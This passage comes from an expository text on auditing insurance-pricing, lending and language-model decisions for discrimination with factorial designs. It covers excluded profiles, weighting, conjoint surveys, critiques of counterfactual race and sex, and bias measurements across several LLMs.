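In a full grid, the share of profiles that a rule removes is the product of the shares of the levels it names. The Italian rule removes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the profiles, or 432 of 2,592.

Two rules may exclude some of the same profiles, and simply adding their counts would subtract those profiles twice. Suppose the form also rejected 18-year-olds in claims class 18, which is one of six classes. By itself, that rule would remove 1/3 × 1/6 × 2,592 = 144 profiles, but half of those drivers have the Bravo and are already gone. The *inclusion–exclusion* formula corrects for the overlap:

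removed = |A| + |B| − |A and B| = 432 + 144 − 72 = 504.

This leaves 2,088 profiles. With three rules, the auditor counts the excluded profiles by adding the number that break each rule, subtracting the number that break each pair of rules, and adding back the number that break all three.

These shares hold only in the full grid. After the Bravo rule removes 432 profiles, 18-year-olds make up a fifth of the remaining 2,160 instead of a third.

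A program can delete every profile that breaks a rule, but the formula is still useful for checking the program. An auditor who typed "or" instead of "and" in the Bravo rule would delete every 18-year-old and every Bravo, leaving 864 profiles instead of 2,160.

### Complete and incomplete blocks

The five context factors in the 2020 audit have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 216 combinations, each of which would make a block of 12 profiles. The Bravo rule concerns only age and car, which are both context factors, so it removes 36 whole blocks. The other 180 blocks are complete, so every protected pair in them has both profiles.

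Each group therefore has the same mix of ages and cars, so the rule can't bias the comparison of men with women, or of drivers born in Ghana with drivers born in Milan. The averages do cover a different set of contexts from the full grid, with less weight on 18-year-olds.

A rule that involves a protected feature removes some profiles from a block and leaves the rest. Suppose the site rejected drivers born in Ghana or Laos who had no claims record. Thirty of the 180 blocks contain drivers without a record, and each would shrink from 12 profiles to 8. The audit would lose 60 of its 1,080 gender pairs, 60 of the 360 pairs that compare Ghana with Milan, and 60 of the 360 that compare Laos with Milan.

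The average price for each birthplace would then be misleading. If drivers without a record pay more than most, the average for Ghana leaves out some expensive profiles that the average for Milan includes, and the surcharge for being born in Ghana looks too small. Paired differences avoid this error because they use only contexts where both drivers get a price. They don't measure anything about drivers born in Ghana who have no record, and no statistical method can recover those prices. The auditor should report the rule as a finding, since the site would be turning people away because of where they were born.

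### What one missing price does to the averages

Some invented prices show the damage to the context factors. Suppose an insurer charges a base price of €500, plus €600 for an 18-year-old or €200 for a 25-year-old, plus €300 for a powerful car. An auditor can ask for five of the six prices:

| Age | Small car | Powerful car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | €1,100 | not allowed | €1,100 |
| 25 | €700 | €1,000 | €850 |
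| 32 | €500 | €800 | €650 |
| Average | €767 | €900 | |

The powerful car costs €300 more at both ages where the comparison is possible, but the column averages differ by only €133 because only the small-car average includes the high prices for 18-year-olds. The gap between ages 18 and 25 also shrinks, from €400 to €250, because half of the prices for 25-year-olds, but none for 18-year-olds, are for the powerful car. Only the gap between ages 25 and 32 is correct, since drivers of both ages can have either car.

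The error can reverse the sign of an effect. If 18-year-olds paid an extra €1,200 instead of €600, the small-car average would rise to €967 and the powerful car would seem to save drivers €67. Repeating the same five queries would not correct this, because the averages would stay the same.

Fabris and colleagues used averages of this kind to rank their factors. They plotted the mean price of all profiles at each level, so their plots probably understate the effects of both age and car. Their conclusion that these are among the strongest factors still holds, because the error makes both look weaker. The averages for city, claims class and distance are not affected, because every level of those factors has the same mix of ages and cars.

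The gap in the number of quotes between 18- and 32-year-olds is less certain, because only the older group included drivers of the Bravo. Comparing only drivers of the small car would show how much of the gap comes from age.

The missing price also limits what the auditor can learn about the interaction between age and car. All six prices would determine six quantities: the overall average, two age effects, one car effect and two interaction effects, but five prices can determine only five. The auditor can still check whether the powerful car adds the same amount to the price at 25 as at 32, but not whether it would add the same amount at 18. The main effect of the car is also unknown, because it is an average over all three ages.

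Larger gaps remove more interaction effects. Chelius and Hoffmann's *Analysis of Variance with Structural Zeroes* considers a four-by-four table with a two-by-two hole. The full table has nine independent interaction effects, and the four missing cells reduce these to five. The paper's practical example is a brain scan on a rectangular grid, where some points lie outside the brain. It calls these points *structural zeroes* and distinguishes them from values lost to equipment failure. An analyst can reasonably estimate a lost value, but a point outside the brain has no value to estimate. In an audit, the price for someone who cannot legally drive is a structural zero, whereas a quote lost to a timeout is a lost value.

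### Six ways to deal with the gap

The table applies each repair to the invented prices.

| Repair | Powerful car compared with small | Age 18 compared with 25 | What it assumes or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only where both levels exist | €300, for ages 25 and 32 | €400, for the small car | Each effect describes a different set of drivers |
| Split the grid into complete parts | €300, for ages 25 and 32 | €400, for the small car | Several analyses that share some data |
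| Drop age 18 | €300 | unknown | No results for the youngest drivers |
| Drop the powerful car | unknown | €400 | No results for cars |
| Tie car to age (small at 18, powerful at 25 and 32) | unknown | €100, mixing age and car | No way to separate the two effects |
| Fit a model without interactions | €300, for all ages | €400, for both cars | Assumes the car adds the same amount at every age |

Comparing only where both levels exist is a good default, because it assumes nothing about a price that nobody can get. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* works out what this method estimates when one of eight combinations is missing. Libgober's emails to lawyers can illustrate the result. Suppose he had been unable to write as a white man earning $40,000. To estimate the effect of race, he would also have had to leave out the black man earning $40,000, who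 no longer had a white counterpart. The other six profiles give

[(5 + 2 + 6) − (2 + 2 + 3)] / (3 × 12) = 6/36 = 0.1667,

compared with 0.1875 in the full design. The estimate now averages over three kinds of client instead of four, which mixes in a third of several interactions:

estimate = race + (−race × gender + race × income + race × gender × income)/3.

(The paper's formula also includes the interaction of the other two factors, here gender × income, but that interaction cancels within each pair, and the version above reproduces the 0.1667.) To estimate the effect of gender, Libgober would have had to leave out the white woman earning $40,000 instead, so the two estimates would come from different sets of emails.

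The paper also suggests using only four profiles, which here are the women earning $40,000 and the men earning $80,000. The race estimate then includes the full three-factor interaction but no other effects. This is an improvement if that interaction is close to zero, as engineers often assume. In Libgober's data, the four-profile estimate is 0.25, which is further from the full result, and it uses only 48 of the 84 lawyers who received the seven available profiles.

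The insurance grid can be split into one part with 25- and 32-year-olds in either car (1,728 profiles) and another with all three ages in the small car (1,296 profiles). The two parts share 864 profiles. Each is a full factorial design, so the auditor can estimate every effect and interaction within it by the usual formulas. Chelius and Hoffmann think this is probably the worst of the three methods they compare, because the shared data can give two answers for the same interaction and some patterns of disallowed profiles do not divide neatly into full factorial parts. These objections matter less for an audit with one simple rule, such as this one. The auditor can still answer two sensible questions, how much a powerful car adds to an experienced driver's premium and how much being young adds to the premium for a small car.

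Dropping a level is simpler and restores a full grid, as when the 2024 auditors removed age 18. They could instead have restored the grid by replacing the Bravo with the most powerful car a new driver may use, but this would have reduced the contrast between the cars.

### Tied factors in an Irish audit

An auditor ties two factors together by letting the level of one determine the level of the other. Byrne did this in *Pricing risk* (2024), an audit of ten Irish car insurers that used a program to collect nearly 40,000 quotes. The invented drivers were 25, 40 or 60 years old. Byrne set their driving experience to their age minus 18, and the years they had held a policy in their own name to their age minus 19. Combining the three levels of each factor freely would have given 27 combinations, including a 25-year-old with 42 years of driving experience, whereas tying the factors together left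 three combinations, all believable.

The audit therefore cannot show whether insurers charge for youth, inexperience or a short insurance history. Byrne calls age a "perfect proxy" for the other two. An auditor could separate age from experience by using every possible pair of the two. If the experience levels are 7, 22 and 42 years, a 25-year-old can have only 7, a 40-year-old can have 7 or 22, and a 60-year-old can have any of the three. The auditor could then compare 40- and 60-year-olds with equal experience, although some of these six pairs describe people who learned to drive unusually late.

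Byrne varied other features more freely. The audit covered 20 places in six counties, chosen to differ in house prices, crime, deprivation and ethnic diversity, and used names that suggested gender and ethnicity. Place had the largest effect on premiums after age and claims history. Premiums were higher in areas with more crime, deprivation and ethnic diversity, but people with different names in the same place got similar prices. Place also interacted with drivers' histories, so past claims, penalty points or the lack of a no-claims bonus raised premiums disproportionately in expensive areas.

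Byrne compared average prices predicted by a regression, found no difference between men and women, and concluded that the EU ban on pricing by gender is working well in Ireland. This is weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds, because averages can hide differences that cancel out, as the Italian audit of 2020 showed. Byrne's short paper does not report how often matched men and women got different prices.

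### Filling the gap with a model

A model estimates the missing price by assuming a formula. If the powerful car adds the same amount at every age, the missing price is €1,100 + €300 = €1,400. But many insurers may multiply instead. The powerful car costs 1.43 times as much as the small one at age 25 and 1.6 times as much at 32. Applying the average ratio of 1.51 at age 18 gives about €1,660. The five known prices favour addition, because the difference is the same at both ages and the ratio is not. If the prices were noisy, the auditor might not be able to tell which formula fits better. Even a perfect fit at 25 and 32 would not prove that the formula holds at 18.

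*Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (2023) presents a more cautious method for records of real people. The method weights each observation so that the data resemble a balanced factorial design, assuming that high-order interactions are negligible. It does not allow negative weights, because these would extrapolate beyond the data. The estimate of €1,400 breaks this condition. It adds half of each powerful-car price at ages 25 and 32 to the price for an 18-year-old with a small car, then subtracts half of each small-car price at 25 and 32, which gives those two prices negative weights.

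Statistical software can hide such assumptions. If an auditor fits a regression with every interaction, the program drops the terms it cannot estimate, which amounts to assuming that they are zero. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* warns that the usual output does not make clear which effects are mixed together.

Chelius and Hoffmann found that SAS, a widely used statistics package, can give different results for the same data when a table has missing cells. When they flipped such a table from left to right, the Type IV sum of squares for one factor, which measures how much variation the factor explains, rose from 36.0 to 40.9 because the program was testing a different hypothesis. *6.3.8 Empty Cells*, a section of the handbook *SAS for Linear Models*, acknowledges that no packaged program has a single best solution for every case. An auditor should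 therefore choose the comparison first and then specify it in the program.

### Restricted randomisation in surveys

Political scientists face the same problem in *conjoint* surveys, where people choose between invented profiles with randomly drawn features. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes a survey in which Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit. Each immigrant had nine features, such as education, profession and country of origin, which could be combined in 1,478,400 ways.

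The researchers excluded two kinds of immigrant profile. The first were doctors, research scientists, computer programmers and financial analysts with less than two years of college. The second were people fleeing persecution from countries other than Iraq, Sudan or Somalia. The education rule excludes 307,200 profiles and the persecution rule excludes 344,960, with 71,680 excluded by both. This leaves 897,920 of the 1,478,400 possible profiles.

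Respondents judged only 14,018 profiles, so most of the combinations never appeared. A program drew each profile at random from those the rules allowed, a method known as *restricted randomisation*. Plain averages are then biased, as with the insurance prices. Only immigrants with a degree could be doctors, so a preference for doctors would make a degree look more valuable than it is.

Hainmueller and colleagues solve this by comparing education levels within each profession and averaging the differences:

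effect = Σ wᵣ [ȳ(t₁, r) − ȳ(t₀, r)].

Here t₁ and t₀ are the two levels of education, ȳ is the share of profiles that respondents chose, and r ranges over the professions allowed at both levels. The weights wᵣ add up to 1 and come from the probabilities that the researchers used to draw the profiles. For example, if college raises support by 10 points for janitors and 20 points for teachers, and both professions are equally likely, the effect is 15 points. Research scientists get a weight of zero because the survey contains none without college.

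The formula requires that, within each profession, the program drew education independently of the other features. A regression gives the same answer if it includes all interactions between education and profession. In the real survey, a college degree raised the chance of admission by 18 percentage points compared with no formal education, but this estimate applies only to professions open to both groups.

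The researchers warn that badly chosen weights could exaggerate an effect, and they suggest weighting every allowed combination equally unless there is a strong reason not to. They also suggest drawing odd combinations rarely instead of banning them, which leaves open the option of studying them later. This works in a survey because a respondent can give an opinion on a research scientist with no schooling, but an auditor cannot do it when a website rejects the profile.

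Later methods still compare like with like. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) reanalyses the immigration survey to find groups of respondents who react similarly. In comparing doctors with gardeners, it leaves out profiles with only a fourth-grade education, since no doctor profile could have so little schooling.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) presents a method that lets researchers check the results as often as they like and stop once they have enough data. In simulations with no real effect, checking ordinary p-values after every ten respondents produced a false positive about 35% of the time, while the new method kept the rate below 5%. The method works for any weighted sum of regression coefficients that measures a well-defined effect, so it should also suit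 the restricted comparison, although the paper's main examples draw every feature independently.

If the grid is too large to test in full, an auditor can use restricted randomisation, drawing contexts at random from those the system allows and submitting each one with every value of the protected attribute.

### When a refusal is a result

An auditor should leave out a profile if no real person could truthfully give those answers and want a decision. If such a person could exist, the auditor should record the refusal as a result. For example, an audit of car insurance can leave out 18-year-olds with a Bravo, because they cannot lawfully drive one. But some 18-year-olds do drive a Panda and need insurance, so the auditor should record it if a company never quotes for them. Fabris and colleagues treated such missing quotes as an outcome in its own right.

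Auditors also need to check whether an error message reflects a technical limit or a lending decision. If temporary workers get an error message when they request €10,000 or more, it looks like a technical check, but the lender is refusing them larger loans. An auditor who deleted those loans as inadmissible would miss this. Auditors also have to keep profiles that break any rule the audit is meant to check. For example, they can only find out whether a lender turns away 17-year-olds, as the law requires, by submitting applications with that age.

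Refusals need a separate column in the data, because mixing them with prices can hide discrimination. Suppose an insurer charges €500 in 80 safe contexts and €1,000 in 20 risky ones. It offers men a price in all 100 contexts but refuses women in the risky ones. Men's quotes then average €600 and women's €500, so women seem to get a better deal. In the 80 contexts where both get a price, the prices are the same, which looks like equal treatment. Only the share of applicants with an offer, 100% of men and 80% of women, shows that the insurer refuses women whom it would insure if they were men. Entering each refusal as a price of €0 would lower women's average to €400 and make their deal seem even better.

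Excluding profiles from the design can also change the overall refusal rate. One company in the 2020 audit quoted for everyone except 18-year-olds, so it appeared on 80% of the pages. In the full grid, where a third of the drivers are 18, it would have appeared on 67%. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately for each age.

Some refusals are accidents, such as timeouts. An auditor can send the profile again on another day to help distinguish a timeout from a rule, since a timeout should not recur every time. This is harder on comparison sites, where a company that does not quote may be missing from the results with no error message. These absences matter to customers, since *Testing software for non-discrimination* reports that 54% of people who took out car or motorbike insurance in Italy in 2022 consulted such a site. An auditor can list every company that appears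 at least once during the audit and then record which are missing for each query.

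## Unlikely profiles and the comparison with all else equal

An *unlikely profile* is one that a system accepts as input but that describes few or no real people. A full factorial design contains many unlikely profiles because it includes every combination of levels, however rare. These profiles can reveal a forbidden rule, but they make it harder to estimate how much the rule harms people. They are also relevant to a dispute about whether two applicants can differ only in race or gender.

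### Equal weights and real drivers

The 2020 audit of Italian car insurance used 2,160 profiles, 360 for each of six birthplaces. Italy had 69 Laotian citizens at the time, so there were about five Laos-born profiles for every Laotian in the country, compared with one Romanian-born profile for about every 3,000 Romanians.

Very young drivers and drivers in claims classes above 4 are also rare among Italian policyholders, so Fabris and colleagues called the 288 profiles of 32-year-olds in classes 0 and 4 the most representative in their sample. Those profiles make up 13% of the design, so the other 87% dominate any average across the full design. Even the 288 profiles are not a cross-section of Italian drivers, since 48 of them list Laos as the driver's birthplace.

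Percentiles have the same limitation. A surcharge of at least €521 in one of every twenty Ghana–Milan pairs doesn't mean that one in twenty Ghana-born drivers pays that much.

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose an insurer charges drivers born in Ghana more than drivers born in Milan. The last column gives the share of its Ghana-born customers who fit each description.

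| Driver | Born in Milan | Born in Ghana | Surcharge | Share of Ghana-born customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 32, no claims | €400 | €420 | €20 | 85% |
| Age 32, several claims | €800 | €1,000 | €200 | 10% |
| Age 18, no claims | €900 | €1,000 | €100 | 4% |
| Age 18, several claims | €1,800 | €2,280 | €480 | 1% |

With equal weights, the average surcharge is

(20 + 200 + 100 + 480)/4 = €200.

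With the customers' shares as weights, it is

0.85 × 20 + 0.10 × 200 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 480 = €45.80.

Both figures are correct. The first is the main effect of birthplace in the design, and the second is the average extra amount Ghana-born customers pay because of their birthplace. If the insurer has 1,000 such customers, the surcharge costs them €45,800 a year, not the €200,000 obtained by multiplying the main effect by 1,000.

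Equal weights can also make the harm look too small. If the insurer charged €100 extra only to 32-year-olds with no claims, the equal-weight average would be €25, but customers born in Ghana would pay €85 more on average.

If an auditor drops the row for an 18-year-old with several claims because the profile seems too strange, the equal-weight average falls from €200 to €107. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) treats such an omission as a choice of weights. Dropping a combination sets its weight to zero and scales up the other weights, but it doesn't imply that the combination never occurs. Weighting every profile equally is also a choice, though researchers seldom defend it. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint surveys in which 88% of the articles drew every feature with equal probabilities and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their probabilities in the main text.

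Realistic weights require data on how features combine. Suppose the auditor knows only that 5% of the Ghana-born customers are 18 and that 11% have several claims. The average surcharge could then be anything from €44 (if no 18-year-old has several claims) to €54 (if all of them do).

### For and against unlikely profiles

One reason to keep unlikely profiles is that fairness through unawareness, the rule being tested, covers every combination of features. A surcharge breaks it even if only one customer in a hundred would pay. A rare profile can also reveal how a pricing rule came about. For example, the surcharge for Laos-born drivers can hardly be based on claims data, and Fabris and colleagues thought it might even be inadvertent. If the insurer groups Laos with other distant countries, the Laos profile also represents customers from all of them, who may be numerous together.

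The argument against using unlikely profiles is that a list of violations shows little about how many people suffer from them. Fabris and colleagues acknowledged that their driver profiles did not fully represent the Italian driving population, and they did not try to measure the effect of the discrimination on Italian society. A regulator deciding which insurer to investigate first would want to know whether a surcharge affects 50 people or 50,000. Unlikely profiles also take up queries that the auditor could use for common ones.

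In most audits, the auditor can both look for violations in the full grid and then estimate the harm with realistic weights. Leavitt shows that anyone who has results for every combination can apply any set of weights afterwards. An auditor who leaves out the rare profiles at the start can't check them for violations.

Even with good weights, an audit measures harm only at the point where the program gives its answer. Vecchione and colleagues trace this limitation through the history of audit studies. In the community self-surveys of the 1940s and 1950s, residents interviewed one another about discrimination, and researchers trained and supported them. According to a 1951 manual, people trust knowledge they have gathered themselves and are more likely to act on it. Such partnerships later declined because they took a lot of work and did little for academic careers, while journals came to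 expect more statistical rigour. By the 2000s many employers and landlords took applications online, which also favoured invented applicants over human testers.

This change gave researchers control and scale, but they saw only what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the process. In an analysis of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. Similarly, an audit of insurance quotes cannot show how the insurer handles claims.

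One modern method uses real people again. The news organisation The Markup recruited volunteers who installed a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. An auditor could learn which profiles are common from a panel of drivers who shared their quotes, but the drivers would differ in too many ways for the auditor to isolate the effect of birthplace.

### Letting the other features vary

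Leavitt goes further and questions whether researchers should hold everything else fixed at all. One of the paper's examples is a French study of job applications from a Muslim and a Christian, both of Senegalese origin. Keeping the origin the same separates religion from ethnicity. But the French debate is mainly about Muslims whose families came from North Africa and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither.

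Write y(z, v) for the average response to a profile from group z (0 or 1) with other features v. The usual comparison is

all-else-equal effect = Σ ρ(v) [y(1, v) − y(0, v)],

where the weights ρ(v) are the same for both groups. Leavitt's alternative gives each group its own weights, q₁ and q₀, which reflect how common each combination is within that group:

within-group effect = Σ q₁(v) y(1, v) − Σ q₀(v) y(0, v).

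(Leavitt writes about race and calls this the within-race effect.)

The two can disagree about the same data. In an American experiment, Hispanic adults listened to a recorded campaign speech by an invented politician, whom the researchers introduced either as Josh Martin, who is white, or as Josué Martínez, who is Latino. Some versions included two sentences in Spanish, with either an American or a native accent. The listeners rated the politician from 0 to 1:

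| Politician | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Martin | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Josué Martínez | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Leavitt took the weights from real candidates for the US House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish. Among them, 96% of the Anglo candidates had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanic candidates had a native one. The within-group effect is

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) = 0.10,

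which is statistically significant. The all-else-equal effect is −0.01, which is not. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward a Hispanic candidate, as long as he speaks Spanish the way most Hispanic candidates do.

That conclusion depends on counting the accent as part of being Hispanic. Listeners who cared only about the accent would have produced almost the same 0.10. The evidence for a preference based on ethnicity itself comes from the all-English speech, where listeners who took the politician to be Hispanic because of his name and label rated him about 0.14 higher.

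The same problem makes the within-group effect unsuitable for testing unawareness. For the invented lender who ignores gender but charges by type of job, the all-else-equal effect of gender is zero, while the within-group effect is the full 0.8-point gap between women and men.

The all-else-equal comparison also has a drawback when the groups live in very different circumstances. Leavitt gives an invented example in which people under arrest differ in two features, whether police arrested them in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and whether they have a long criminal record. Among black arrestees, 60% have both features and 5% have neither, while among white arrestees the figures are reversed. The remaining 35% of each group have exactly one. A comparison that gives each profile the same weight for both groups must either keep to profiles typical of both, which describe only that 35%, or include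 profiles that fit only 5% of one group.

### Can race or gender change alone?

Some critics object to the idea of changing race alone, whatever weights the experiment uses. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual view of discrimination, which is that someone would have been treated better had only their race been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that audit studies cannot measure the effect of race alone because "there is no such thing to measure".

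The argument starts from the theory that race is a social category created by slavery, segregation and other institutions, not a biological trait. If so, a person's race affects how others interpret everything else about them. Suppose a researcher gives a black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. An employer who knows that black neighbourhoods often have worse schools may read the two diplomas differently. The researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, but the black applicant would then be unusual, and the employer might draw other conclusions from that. Any attempt to correct the comparison requires a judgement about how race works in that society.

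Kohler-Hausmann makes the same point about sex, using the example of a man and a woman who wear identical skirts to job interviews. Their clothes and résumés are the same, yet nobody would say they differ only in sex. Whether turning the man away is discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear.

Kohler-Hausmann still calls audit studies important and valuable. In her view, they persuade us because most people agree that applicants with these qualifications deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. A difference in outcomes is not enough by itself, because an employer who disliked freckles would also treat otherwise similar people differently. Freckles, however, have no comparable history of exclusion.

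Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a similar objection to causal diagrams in which arrows run from sex to its supposed effects. Such diagrams assume *modularity*, meaning that one arrow can change while the others stay the same. They draw an analogy with religion, where going to Mass on Sunday is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, but a modular diagram implies that it would.

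In the 1970s, graduate schools at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The standard causal analysis holds the department fixed and looks for a direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that holding the department fixed leaves out the association of mathematics with men, which they consider part of what sex means in our society and part of what laws against discrimination are meant to change.

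Many researchers try to avoid the difficulty by studying the race that a decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant approach, but they also challenge it. Leavitt retells their example of a prosecutor who reads two arrest files from Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects a black suspect there and is surprised by a white one. Holding the address fixed therefore creates an unlikely profile, and the same address means something different in each file.

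### Changing a field on a form

An auditor testing a pricing program can reply that the test doesn't require changing anyone's gender. The auditor changes one entry on a form from "male" to "female" and compares the prices. The two submissions are identical in every other respect because each is only a list of values. The equation f(s, x) = f(s′, x) is about such lists, so the auditor can test it without settling what gender is.

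*Testing discrimination in practice* regards most audits as tests of unawareness, and likewise notes that the change made in such a test need not correspond to any meaningful change in a person. For gender in car insurance, unawareness is also the legal question.

The reply also covers the diploma example. Suppose a program has learned from past loans that a temporary job is a worse sign in a woman than in a man. The same job entry then means different things for a man and a woman, as Kohler-Hausmann would expect. But the program can treat the entries differently only by using the gender field, which unawareness rules out. In a factorial design, this appears as an interaction between gender and type of job.

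The answer is less simple with human testers. In an American study of car dealers, 38 testers bargained at about 150 dealerships, and black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The researchers matched the testers' age, education and clothes and gave them a script, but did not try to remove differences in accent. That was right if accent is part of being black in America, but if accent is a separate trait, it may explain some of the gap. *Testing discrimination in practice* questions whether there is a single correct design and suggests that letting testers bargain in their own way would also have been informative.

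Changing a name isolates ethnicity less well than changing a form field, but better than switching human testers. In ratings that Leavitt cites, Americans judged the name Josué to be more foreign, slightly more working-class and less Republican than typically white names. An audit that signals ethnicity through names therefore measures the effect of everything those names suggest.

Part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument still holds for a form with a gender box. An audit can show that a program uses the gender entry, but not why using it is wrong when using engine size is acceptable. The auditor has to take that reason from the law, and lawmakers based it on a view of how women and men have been treated.

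### When the form has no such field

The reply works only if there is an entry to change. If the insurer deletes the gender box, the program passes automatically because an auditor has nothing to test.

Sometimes deleting an attribute doesn't remove the information. An Italian tax code contains the holder's gender and place of birth, so an insurer that asks for the code still receives both. An auditor can submit two codes that differ only in the birthplace part and the final check letter, and the reply still applies.

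It does not work for a feature that is merely more common in one group. Suppose an insurer asks where drivers live but not where they were born, and charges €500 in Milan and €900 in Naples. Of its Milan-born customers, 95% live in Milan and 5% in Naples. Of those born in Naples, 10% live in Milan and 90% in Naples. The averages are

- born in Milan: 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 900 = €520
- born in Naples: 0.10 × 500 + 0.90 × 900 = €860

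The all-else-equal effect of birthplace is zero however the profiles are weighted, because the insurer never learns the birthplace. The within-group effect is €340. An auditor who varied the address would find a difference of €400 between the cities, but would need figures on where people live to work out how this affects people born in Naples.

Audits that hold proxies fixed miss gaps that arise through those proxies. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the two résumés in a pair listed the same kind of neighbourhood. *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that the experiment probably underestimated how much morally irrelevant characteristics affect applicants in real life.

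An auditor can vary the proxy instead. Fabris and colleagues describe an American study by Ong and Stoll (2007), who collected 836 car insurance quotes, changing only the ZIP code. After adjusting for risk, they found higher premiums in areas with more poor residents and more black residents. The experiment showed that the address changed the price. The link to race and the adjustment for risk both came from neighbourhood statistics, and the adjustment is open to the usual disputes about regression.

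Whether the €340 gap is unfair depends on whether an address is a good enough reason for a higher price. Leavitt's framework allows for this judgment with a *mixed effect*, which holds some features fixed and lets the rest vary between groups. Researchers on American health care already hold patients' health fixed, because sicker people need more treatment, but let income vary, because they do not accept poverty as a reason for worse care. In the insurance example, holding the address fixed gives a gap of zero and letting it vary gives €340.

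Italian insurers may currently use the address, so the first figure is the one that matches the law. If parliament passes the reform that would stop postcodes from affecting the price, insurers will no longer be allowed to use the address. An auditor could then test the address the same way as gender, by changing it and nothing else.

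## Factorial experiments on language models

A language model is a program that continues a text. An employer or lender can use one to make decisions by describing an applicant in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, and asking for a yes, a no or a score. An auditor can do the same with invented applicants. Each profile is a paragraph instead of a set of form fields, so the auditor has to consider its wording. The model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and if a prompt describes several applicants, their order can affect the answers.

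### 135 people in 70 decisions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude 2.0. A language model wrote 96 yes-or-no questions about loans, visas, job offers and other decisions, and the researchers kept 70. Each question had gaps for the person's age, gender and race, which the researchers filled with nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial groups. This gave 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 combinations per question and 135 × 70 = 9,450 prompts in total.

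The researchers did not have to repeat the prompts, because they could read the probability p that the model assigned to "yes". They converted it to log-odds:

score = ln[p / (1 − p)].

An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. Measuring effects in log-odds keeps an effect from looking small just because almost everyone gets a yes.

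Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and non-white people than to a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when a name suggested these traits, perhaps partly because the names were weak signals. Human raters matched the Black names to the intended race only 58% of the time. Adding a warning that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, removed most of the differences.

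The grid contained every combination of race and gender, so the researchers could have estimated the interaction between the two from the same 9,450 answers, but they did not.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) used a similar method to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, in English and Dutch. When the prompt stated the applicant's characteristics outright, both models favoured younger people, women and African Americans. Many of the questions produced a near-certain yes or no whoever the applicant was. A bias can go undetected in such cases, so an auditor should write borderline ones.

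### Small effects and what they add up to

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, crossed five two-level factors to produce 32 applicant profiles. Eighteen models rated each profile for a loan, a job interview and a flat on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model repeated every rating ten times, which gave 3 × 32 × 18 × 10 = 17,280 ratings. The table shows the main effects in points.

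| Change | Credit | Hiring | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| White to Black | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| No degree to degree | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |
| Young to old | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Western to non-Western citizen | −0.61 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

White men without degrees had the lowest average rating of the eight groups formed by gender, race and education: 75.9 for credit, 92.7 for hiring and 86.6 for rental. These ratings are almost exactly what the separate small effects of gender, race and education would produce together, so they don't suggest an interaction, which would be an extra penalty for that combination. Subtracting half of each of the three effects from the overall average in each setting gives 75.8, 92.9 and 86.7.

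These are averages over 18 models, and some models showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave Black loan applicants lower ratings than white ones. The audit also used only one financial or professional record per setting. Every loan applicant earned $50,000 and had a credit score of 680, so the audit can't show whether race matters more for applicants with bad credit.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applications from each of three areas, hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted every application under 40 names that suggested race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after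 correction for the number of tests.

The estimates are similar as shares of each rating scale's range. In hiring, Black names raised the rating by 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 1.2% of the range. Chupilkin's effect was 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or 1.1%. For loans, the figures are 1.1% and 0.9%. The two scales may not be comparable, and one audit used names while the other stated race outright. Still, both results are consistent with a slight preference for Black applicants when models rate one person at a time. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points in the opposite direction and not significant.

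### Interactions in freelance hiring

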